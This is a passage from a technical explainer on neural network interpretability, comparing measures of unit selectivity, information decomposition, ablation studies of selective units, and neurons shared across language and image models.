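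Stretching or shifting the activations doesn't change the area under the ROC curve. Making the target more common doesn't change it either, so a high area can be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose a unit fires on all 10 inputs that contain a target and on 100 of the 9,990 that don't. Its area is 0.995, even though 100 of its 110 firings are false alarms.

### Precision and recall of firing

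If we choose a threshold above which a unit counts as firing, we can ask two questions:

precision = P(target | unit fires), recall = P(unit fires | target).

The rare unit has a precision of 10/10 = 1 and a recall of 10/1,009, or about 1%. Either measure alone is easy to score well on, since a unit that fires once, correctly, has perfect precision and a unit that always fires has perfect recall. The unit that always fires would also have a precision of 0.10 here, which is the target's frequency, so precision needs to be compared with that baseline. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high, and is 0.02 for the rare unit.

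Researchers who inspect only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are estimating its precision, because they can't tell from those inputs how often the target occurs when the unit is inactive.

### Mutual information and its bias

Mutual information is the average reduction in our uncertainty about the target when we learn the unit's activation. In bits, it is

*I*(*a*; *y*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *y*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*y*))],

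summed over all combinations of activation and target. Uncertainty itself, called entropy, is the same kind of average: −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). The output in our example has an entropy of 0.4718 bits. Knowing the state of the rare unit reduces this to 0.4685 bits, so the mutual information is 0.0033 bits.

The mutual information between the unit and the output is 0.0033 bits, which is 0.7% of the output's entropy but 29% of the unit's own entropy. The unit's entropy is only 0.0114 bits because it is almost always off. Each time the unit fires, an output with a probability of 0.1009 becomes certain, which provides log₂(1/0.1009) = 3.3 bits.

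Mutual information detects any statistical relation, including nonlinear ones that correlation misses. It does not show what the relation is or whether later layers can use it. It is also hard to apply to real-valued activations, which may differ on every input and so identify the input completely. Researchers therefore usually sort activations into bins, and the result depends on how the bins are chosen.

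With limited data, chance patterns look like information. If a unit has *K* activation levels, the target has *L* values, and the two are unrelated, the estimate from *n* inputs will on average be about

(*K* − 1)(*L* − 1) / (2*n* ln 2) bits

instead of zero. With 20 levels, an on-off target and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.014 bits, about four times what the rare unit really carries. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, correct for the bias by extrapolation, estimating how the result would change with unlimited data. Another remedy is to shuffle the targets, repeat the estimate, and see how large it gets by chance.

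### Decoder accuracy and control tasks

A researcher can also train a small model, called a decoder or probe, to predict the target from the activation, and report its accuracy on new inputs. This accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In our example, always answering "no output" is right 89.91% of the time, and a decoder that answers "output" when the rare unit is on raises this to 90.01%.

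A flexible decoder can achieve high accuracy by memorising a label for each value of a unit. If a unit takes a different value for every noun, for example, the decoder could learn which nouns are plural even though the unit's values aren't organised by grammatical number. A control task detects this by giving each noun a random label and training the same decoder to predict it. If the decoder does as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy reflects memorisation. Restricting the decoder to a single threshold also helps, since a threshold can't memorise a separate label for each value.

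### One unit, many verdicts

The table below compares the rare unit with the earlier one, which is on for half of all inputs and has the same link to the output.

| Measure | On for 0.1% of inputs | On for 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| ROC area | 0.505 | 0.955 |
| Correlation | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Mutual information | 0.0033 bits | 0.76 bits |
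| As a share of the unit's entropy | 29% | 76% |
| As a share of the output's entropy | 0.7% | 76% |
| Information on each firing | 3.3 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Decoder accuracy above the best constant guess | 0.1 points | 40 points |

The two units score the same on selectivity and precision. The rare unit ranks higher on information per firing and lower on all the other measures. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, and we should choose the measure according to what we want to know. A firing from a unit that responds only to the word "scissors" is excellent evidence that the subject is plural, so precision is the right measure if we want to interpret a firing. But the unit explains almost nothing about how a model handles plurals in general, and its low recall, correlation and mutual information correctly reflect this.

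### Redundancy and synergy

We can't add up the scores of single units to find out how much a group carries. If two units are exact copies and each carries 1 bit about the subject's number, their scores add up to 2 bits, but together they carry only 1. If an output is the exclusive-or of two units, each unit alone carries 0 bits about the output, but together they carry 1.

Partial information decomposition separates these cases. It splits the information that units A and B jointly carry about a target *y* into four parts:

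*I*(A, B; *y*) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either unit, and synergistic information only from both together. The information in A alone is the redundant part plus A's unique part, and likewise for B. Adding the two single-unit scores therefore counts the redundant part twice and leaves out the synergistic part:

*I*(A; *y*) + *I*(B; *y*) − *I*(A, B; *y*) = redundant − synergistic.

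The scores can even add up to the right total by accident, if redundancy and synergy happen to be equal.

The decomposition has four unknown parts, but we can measure only three quantities: the information in A, in B, and in both together. We therefore have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a common definition of redundancy as the smaller of the two single-unit scores. Suppose the target is a verb's number and tense together, and unit A gives only the number while unit B independently gives only the tense. Each unit carries 1 bit. Under this definition, the units have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although they share no information. Pica and colleagues use a definition that gives each unit 1 bit of unique information, which is more sensible.

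The number of parts also grows rapidly, from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so the full calculation is infeasible for large layers. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, 2022) used the decomposition on small layers of image classifiers and found that information about the label became easier to access in later layers and over training.

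Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by calculating two averages that don't depend on how redundancy is defined. If **X** is the whole group of units, the averages are

redundancy = Σ *I*(Xᵢ; *y*) / *I*(**X**; *y*),

vulnerability = Σ *I*(Xᵢ; *y* | all other units) / *I*(**X**; *y*).

Redundancy is the number of single units that can each provide a typical piece of information. Vulnerability is the number of units whose individual loss would make a typical piece unavailable. If three units each copy the target, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If the target is the exclusive-or of the three units, redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3.

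Both averages can be zero at once. Let the target *y* be 0, 1 or 2, and let *R* be a random number from the same set. Three units hold *R*, *R* + *y* and *R* + 2*y*, with sums taken modulo 3. Each unit alone carries no information about *y*, so scoring the units one at a time would find nothing. Any two of them determine *y*, so deleting them one at a time might also reveal nothing, as long as later layers could recover *y* from the remaining two.

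Gutknecht and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then measured how much accuracy fell when they set each neuron to zero in three layers of five neurons each. A neuron's contribution to vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this loss of accuracy. Weight sizes, activation statistics and a gradient-based score largely failed to predict the loss consistently. Training with one random neuron of a layer switched off at each step cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left overall accuracy essentially unchanged. Deleting a neuron from such a layer reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

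Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain why this kind of training, called dropout, encourages redundancy. If every layer loses a fraction *D* of its units and the code has no redundancy, about (1 − *D*)ᴺ of the network's capacity remains after *N* layers. With *D* = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33%. An error-correcting code can keep about 1 − *D*, or 80%, through all five layers.

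Large language models also show a mixture of redundancy and synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the overall size of each attention head's output while models generated 100 tokens. They decomposed the information that pairs of heads carried over time. Middle layers were mostly synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. Untrained networks didn't show this pattern. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads damaged performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads did, and adding it to the redundant heads did the least damage. The random heads came from the whole model, so the results don't separate the effect of synergy from that of being in a middle layer.

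Researchers can also use the decomposition to check whether a unit's information about the input is the same information that reaches the output. For example, a unit might carry information about both the subject's number and the sentence's length, while only the length information affects the choice of verb. The unit would then be informative about both number and choice, even though its information about number would not affect the choice. Pica and colleagues quantify the overlap with "intersection information", which is the smaller of two redundancies. One is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the unit's response share, and the other is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. The measure is still observational, so, like a correlation, it can be high for a unit that has no effect on the choice.

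### Saliency and selectivity in a model for tables

Two recent studies use mutual information to search for units that specialise in one concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) studies TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables contained emergency department records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one of the 192 coordinates in each of 12 layers, which gives 2,304 units in all.

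Their measure of saliency is

surprisal = −ln(share of units with at least as much information about the concept).

The most informative unit scores ln 2,304 = 7.74. Selectivity is the surprisal for one concept divided by the sum of the unit's surprisals for all concepts. Most units scored low on both measures. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the unit and concept with the best combination of scores. Two of the four pairs were statistically significant. One was a unit in the last layer linked to congenital malformations, with a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73. The other was a unit linked to transport accidents, with a surprisal of 5.80 and a selectivity of 0.62.

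Surprisal measures how a unit ranks against the others, not how much information it carries. A value of 6.13 means that four other units carried at least as much information about congenital malformations. Some unit always ranks first, even if it carries almost no information. Surprisal also can't be significant by itself here, because the correction for multiple tests multiplies the *p*-value by twice the number of unit-concept pairs. Even the top unit's corrected value is twice the number of concepts, which is above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines significance.

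In the interactive tool *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the ranks. Saliency is now the mutual information, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and selectivity is a concept's share of the unit's total saliency. To find the chance level, the tool repeatedly shuffles the sets of diagnoses among the records. Each set stays intact, which preserves the relations between concepts. In a newer, 24-layer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of units were significantly salient and selective.

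One of the best units, in the first layer, responded to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance but much less to volume depletion. The unit thus appears to distinguish diagnoses that the model receives in the same input feature.

Selectivity still depends on the list of concepts, so scores from different lists aren't comparable. A unit with equal information about every concept would score 1/24, or 0.042, on the 24 broadest diagnostic categories, but 0.003 on the 354 most specific codes.

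### Calibrated concept profiles

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of formula. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes this choice explicit for constructs of the Python programming language, such as the `for` loop. The method uses three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its normal role.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, for example "for" inside a comment or a name.
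- Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to the construct.

A program generates the prompts, drawing variable names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 Python files, and logs every choice. Set B is a control because subtracting it removes the response to the word itself.

Set C supplies the unit of measurement. If μ₀ and σ₀ are a neuron's average and standard deviation on ordinary code, then

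*z* = (*a* − μ₀)/σ₀, profile entry = mean of *z* over A − mean of *z* over B.

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to the construct's role is twice its ordinary spread. Wilam measures μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, because a neuron may behave differently at a keyword than at a variable name, or early in a prompt than late. The entry resembles the correlation formula without its last factor, so it doesn't penalise uncommon constructs.

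Wilam generates sets A and B twice, with the same basic code structures but new surroundings. The two resulting profiles differ by a distance *d* = √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is the noise unit for all other comparisons. Nine checks then show how far the readings can be trusted. For OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 MLP neurons, they gave these results:

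| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | Median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | 56 of 720 (median) |
| Does prompt length matter? | For 2.4% of neurons (median), but 55% for `with` |
| Do different proportions of names, lengths and so on matter? | Yes, they move the profile by 2.34 noise units (median) |
| Are the error intervals wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
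| Do A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight constructs tested |
| Does the profile exceed one from shuffled A and B labels? | Yes, 10.7 times the shuffled 95th percentile (median) |
| Does it exceed the difference between halves of one set? | Yes, 12.8 times that null's 95th percentile (median) |
| Does the minimum allowed σ₀ matter? | Hardly |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks are pass-or-fail, and all 31 constructs Wilam tested passed both. The other checks limit what one can claim. The fourth result is especially important because it means that changing the mixture of prompts alters the profile more than drawing new prompts from the same mixture does.

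For each construct, Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries its carriers. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 5%. The carriers of the `for` loop overlapped by 87% between the two draws, but by only 25% to 27% with the carriers of "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building lists. Indented and unindented loops, which begin with different tokens, shared 49% of their carriers. So neither the word alone nor its role alone determines the carriers.

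Wilam tested whether the carriers matter by setting them to zero for 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token. In the fully trained model, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size, equivalent to dividing the correct token's probability by about 1.5. For `try`, the increase was 5.95 nats, a factor of nearly 400.

The choice of scale affected both which neurons were listed as carriers and the size of the effect. When Wilam used one average and spread for all positions, zeroing the carriers raised the error by 0.73 nats more than zeroing random sets did. According to Wilam, setting the scale separately for each position excludes neurons that are large only because of their position, while zeroing large neurons has a larger effect. The spreads also shrank over training, so the response measured in ordinary spreads grew for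 144 of 169 constructs, even though the raw response shrank for 148.

Decoders were less useful for following this development. A linear probe on one layer distinguished set A from set B with a median accuracy of 65% in the untrained model and over 99% at every later checkpoint examined, which left almost no room to compare constructs or checkpoints. The profile covers only concepts named in advance, and Wilam has tested it on one model and one programming language. The two draws also share their basic code structures, so the noise unit understates how much results would vary with entirely new prompts.

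### Tests of neuron explanations

Researchers often summarise a unit in a short description, such as "fires on pets", and score how well the description predicts the unit's activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 metrics for calculating this score. Each test starts with a correct description, represented as a list of the inputs it covers, and makes it less accurate. The missing-labels test removes half of the covered inputs at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A good metric should give both altered descriptions a lower score than the original.

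The table shows how often some of the metrics did so by a noticeable amount, averaged over several vision and language settings:

| Metric | Detected missing labels | Detected extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision of firing | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall of firing | 45.7% | 99.8% |
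| ROC area | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference between averages | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they use the description to predict the unit. Only the first four metrics in the table and intersection over union, which is closely related to F1, passed the tests. Both versions of balanced accuracy failed, and two other metrics were borderline. The tests did not include the class selectivity index or ordinary mutual information. They did include the difference between averages, which is the numerator of the index when there are two classes, and it failed.

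Most failures came from rare units. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description covers only 5 of them. The ROC area falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the 5 missed inputs are a tiny fraction of the 9,995 inputs without the label. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. Correlation was also the best of the metrics at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones on units whose true function was known.

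The low correlation of our rare unit, 0.09, therefore also shows that "fires when the output occurs" is a poor description of the unit, since the output occurs about a hundred times as often as the unit fires. The unit's perfect precision does not reflect this difference in frequency.

Even correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the test inputs from those that activated the unit most strongly and the other half at random. This sampling is common because it reduces labelling, but it makes correlation behave more like precision. Correlation then detected extra labels only 60.3% of the time.

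The test items can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a public collection of scores for learned features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. To produce a score, a language model reads a feature's description and a passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. The program that built the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that used only the number of marks in each passage, and was given the number in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

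Chen found that the level of a score indicates little about the description, but did not find that this flaw had put features in the wrong order. The remedy is to score a shuffled description on the same items, a control much like the one for decoders. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it was given the correct description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's.

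## Do selective units matter more to the output than unselective ones?

Hu and colleagues distinguish the information a model represents from the information it uses, and they support this distinction with two findings. Trained models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily track how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

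Many researchers expected selective units to matter more to the output than unselective ones. According to Meta AI (2020), this idea is appealing because selectivity is easy to understand in human terms and selective units develop in networks trained on many different tasks. For example, image classifiers contain units that activate most strongly for Labrador retrievers, and networks trained to predict the letters of product reviews contain units for positive or negative sentiment. If a unit responds only to Labradors, it seems natural to assume that the unit is necessary for recognising them.

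A higher class selectivity index does not imply that a unit matters more to the output, because the index leaves out both the size of the unit's activations and its outgoing weights. Suppose unit A has an average activation of 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else, while unit B averages 5 for cats and 4 for everything else. A has a selectivity of 1 and B has a selectivity of 1/9, or 0.11. If both feed the network's score for "cat" with a weight of 1, setting A to zero lowers the score of a typical cat image by 0.01, and setting B to zero lowers it by 5. Setting B to 4 instead, which removes only its extra response to cats, still lowers the score by 1, a hundred times as much as removing A. Only experiments can determine whether trained networks contain many units like A.

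### Deleting units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues began the dispute with an experiment in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They calculated the selectivity of each unit in trained image classifiers, deleted the units, and measured how much accuracy fell. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), they found little relation between a unit's selectivity and its importance, and critical units were just as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

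Morcos and colleagues also compared whole networks. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and in some comparisons did worse. A 2018 follow-up confirmed the results for single units, but deleting units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy between units could explain the difference.

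Language models gave similar results. Donnelly and Roegiest, for example, deleted a neuron that was highly selective for sentiment and found a negligible loss of performance.

Properties other than selectivity might predict a unit's importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated how important the unit was for classification. The size of a single weight is a less reliable indicator. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked every connection of several image classifiers by the size of its weight, then by how much accuracy fell when they set that weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

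Chen and colleagues also show that a part can matter a great deal to a network as it stands and still be replaceable through retraining. When they removed the largest 10% of the weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. Removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% caused the permanent damage, and networks recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights. These results are about weights, and each unit has many, so they don't directly settle what makes a unit important.

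### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues. They also deleted single units, but measured the loss of accuracy separately for each class. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhou's group found that a small number of units dominates the accuracy of particular classes, and overall accuracy can easily hide the loss from deleting those units.

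A calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and has no effect on the others. Deleting an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on every class. If all classes are equally common, the losses are:

| Deleted unit | Loss on the worst-hit class | Overall loss, 1,000 classes | Overall loss, 10 classes |
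|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50 points | 0.05 points | 5 points |
| Unselective | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Measured by overall accuracy, the unselective unit looks ten times as important as the selective one when there are 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet collection of photographs. When there are 10 classes, as in the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the selective unit looks ten times as important as the unselective one. Measured by accuracy on the worst-hit class, the selective unit looks a hundred times as important in both cases. Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. could therefore both be right about the same network.

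This choice of outcome probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed units that detect particular kinds of object and measured the loss class by class. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that some interpretable units have a causal role, but they also cite evidence from Morcos and colleagues that selectivity predicts importance poorly. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found that, within one network, some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some not at all. Wilam's ablations in a code model also used an outcome matched to the concept.

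Chance affects per-class results more than overall accuracy, however. Suppose that deleting a unit turns 1% of images from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, spread at random over 1,000 classes, so overall accuracy doesn't change. With 50 test images per class, about one class in a thousand will still have a net loss of at least four correct answers, or 8 percentage points. Anyone who searches for the worst-hit class will find it and may conclude that the unit is specialised. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the class on one set of images and measuring the loss on another, or by naming the class in advance from what activates the unit.

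Naming the class in advance also gives a better test of selectivity. Accuracy on Labradors can depend mostly on a few units that don't respond mainly to Labradors. For example, a unit that responds to cats could matter for Labradors by lowering the Labrador score whenever a cat appears. To connect selectivity with importance, an experimenter has to show that the class that activates the unit is also the class whose accuracy falls when the unit is removed.

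### Training networks to be less selective

Deletion experiments are performed on finished networks, which have already organised themselves around the units they have. They can show that a particular unit matters, but *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out that they cannot show whether it helps a network to have selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by changing what the network was trained to do. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

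loss = classification error − α × average selectivity of the units.

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α at zero, training proceeds as usual.

Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's test accuracy by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and on every dataset they tried.

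These networks must still have represented the classes, because they could tell them apart. The information was spread over patterns of activity across multiple units, as in the earlier example of two units that hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*.

The experiment is the best evidence that networks don't need class-selective units, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The penalty applies to averages over classes, so if several classes of image contain stripes, it has little effect on a unit that responds only to stripes, even though that unit is highly selective for a visual feature. The experiment also doesn't show what class-selective units do in a network trained without the penalty, which could depend on them even if a network trained with it does not.

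### Strong activations and the rest of the range

Researchers usually judge what a unit is selective for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but much of the unit's effect may come from other inputs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the 1% of images that show dogs. On the other 99%, its activation is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unit adds its activation directly to some output, so setting that activation to zero changes the output by the size of the activation.

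The dog images contribute 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 to the average size of this change. The other images contribute 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79, because the average size of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 is about 0.80. Dog images therefore account for only about 11% of the unit's total effect, even though they produce all of its strongest activations. If we square the changes before averaging them, which gives large changes more weight, the share rises to about 50%.

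In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations of neurons in image models account for only a very small percentage of the neurons' causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different from those behind the highest ones. A deletion test can therefore appear to contradict a unit's label when the label describes only the top of the unit's range. They proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which covers more of its range than a single label does.

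### Separating what activates a unit from what it drives

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience for the two halves of a unit's role. Its receptive field is what in the input activates it, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Selectivity concerns only the receptive field. A unit's contribution combines both. The simplest estimate is

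contribution = *h* × ∂*y*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the unit's activation, *y* is the chosen output and ∂*y*/∂*h* is how fast the output changes with the activation. A unit with an activation of 4 and a derivative of −0.5 contributes −2. It is strongly active, but it works against the output.

This estimate can fail when the output levels off. If *y* equals *h* up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, the derivative at an activation of 3 is zero, so the unit's estimated contribution is also zero, although removing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0. Melander and colleagues mainly use integrated gradients, which average the derivative over steps between a baseline and the actual value. With a baseline of zero, the derivative is 1 for the first third of the way to 3 and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average of 1/3 by the activation of 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

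They applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the network's highest class score as the output. Each of its units, called channels, detects the same pattern at every position in the image. For each of 50,000 images, they summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel. At every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many active channels contribute little to the decision. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the winning class's score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. In later layers, these positive and negative effects became largely independent of each other.

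Melander and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. They ran the same procedure on activations for comparison, and each version gave them a list of channels to delete for each class. Deleting 2% of the channels, chosen from the two contribution groups most closely related to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet classes, destroying a network's ability to recognise the target class took fewer deletions with the contribution-based lists than with the activation-based ones. Keeping only the channels on the contribution-based lists also preserved recognition of the target class better.

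This comparison bears directly on the dispute because the two lists differed only in how the channels were chosen. The network and the method of deletion were the same. Channels' contributions predicted the damage better than their activations did. Contributions had some advantage, however, because they are calculated from the network's own class score, unlike activations. The deletions also removed groups of channels, so the results do not show how well a contribution predicts the effect of losing a single channel. In a vision transformer, contributions again gave better lists than activations, but the deletions worked less well than in ResNet-50.

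### Face units in networks and brains

Selective units can also be dispensable because other units carry the same information. Hu and colleagues give an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode task features from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) report a similar result with artificial units. They showed 36 trained vision networks the images that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene areas in the human brain. A unit counted as face-selective if, by a strict criterion, it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. All the trained networks had selective units, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes.

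The researchers then trained linear models to predict activity in the corresponding brain areas from the networks' units. Removing the selective units did not make the predictions worse, and predictions from the selective units alone were less accurate than those from the full set. Information about how these brain areas respond was therefore spread widely across the networks.

Hu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts importance for a task, but the test measured prediction of human brain activity, not the networks' own performance at recognising images. The finding shows that many units carry the information, but not which of them the networks use.

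The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the label "face-selective". The face area's responses to 515 natural images were almost the same across people, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement noise. Even in the network most similar to the brain, the correlation between face-selective units and the human face area was 0.32 lower than the correlation between people. Units that respond most to the same category can still respond quite differently to everything else, so two units with the same label may well differ in what they do.

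### Neurons that recur across models

Most of this evidence comes from starting with a concept and looking for units that respond to it. Another approach is to look for units that recur across separately trained networks, since these are less likely to be accidents of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights and found that 1% to 5% of neurons were shared.

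Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to models from different families and to much larger ones. They call the shared units Rosetta neurons. For two language models, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text, and line up the positions where their tokens differ.
2. Calculate the correlation between every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in the other.
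3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

If neuron 5 in the first model is most similar to neuron 9 in the second, but neuron 9 is more similar to some other neuron in the first, neuron 5 remains unmatched. The rule does not set a minimum correlation, so two neurons could match without being very similar. To check for false matches, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model, which left only about 20 to 100 matched pairs, compared with hundreds or thousands without shuffling.

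The number of Rosetta neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It followed a power law,

number of Rosetta neurons = *c* × *N*^α,

where *N* is the total number of neurons, *c* is a constant and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 imply about 7 and 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was.

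Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. Dravid and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, with the same amount of training text at every size. The exponent was 0.68, and the fully trained models gave these counts:

| Model | MLP neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
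| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Image models showed the same trend, except for DINOv3, whose counts did not rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suggest this may be because its training includes an extra constraint on the statistics of its intermediate representations. As in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, the training objective seems to affect how much structure appears in single neurons.

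### Why important features might get their own neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model of competition between features. The model assumes superposition, with some features each dominating one neuron while the others share. Let *w*ᵣ be the importance of the feature with rank *r*, meaning how much it helps to reduce the network's errors, and let *s*ᵣ be how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network chooses the isolation scores to maximise

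Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ),

while the scores can add up to no more than a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The logarithm means that each further improvement to an already clean feature is worth less than the last.

At the best allocation, an extra bit of isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. This gives *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ) the same value for all of them. If importance falls as 1/*r*^β and *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

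*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1.

With β = 2 and a cutoff at rank 10, the first feature has an isolation score of 99, the fifth has 3 and the tenth has 0. The scores add up to 145. If a score of at least 3 makes a neuron recognisable across models, there are five Rosetta neurons. Moving the cutoff to rank 20 doubles that number to ten, but it raises the first feature's score to 399 and the total to 618, so the network needs about 4.3 times as many neurons.

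The model predicts that larger networks have more Rosetta neurons, that these make up a smaller share of the total, and that they are cleaner. For large networks, the exponent is 1/β, so the observed range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to β between 2 and about 1.4. The model also implies that selective neurons matter more than others, because the most important features get the cleanest neurons. This implication follows from the assumption that networks allocate their capacity optimally, so it needs a separate test.

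### Selectivity and importance of shared neurons

Measurements agreed with the prediction that Rosetta neurons become more selective in larger models, while other neurons do not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that the model uses to predict each word, and asked whether the neuron favours a small set of words. This is selectivity on the output side. They also used the excess kurtosis of each neuron's input to its nonlinear function. If *x* is that input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

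excess kurtosis = average of ((*x* − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3.

The result is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few extreme values stand out.

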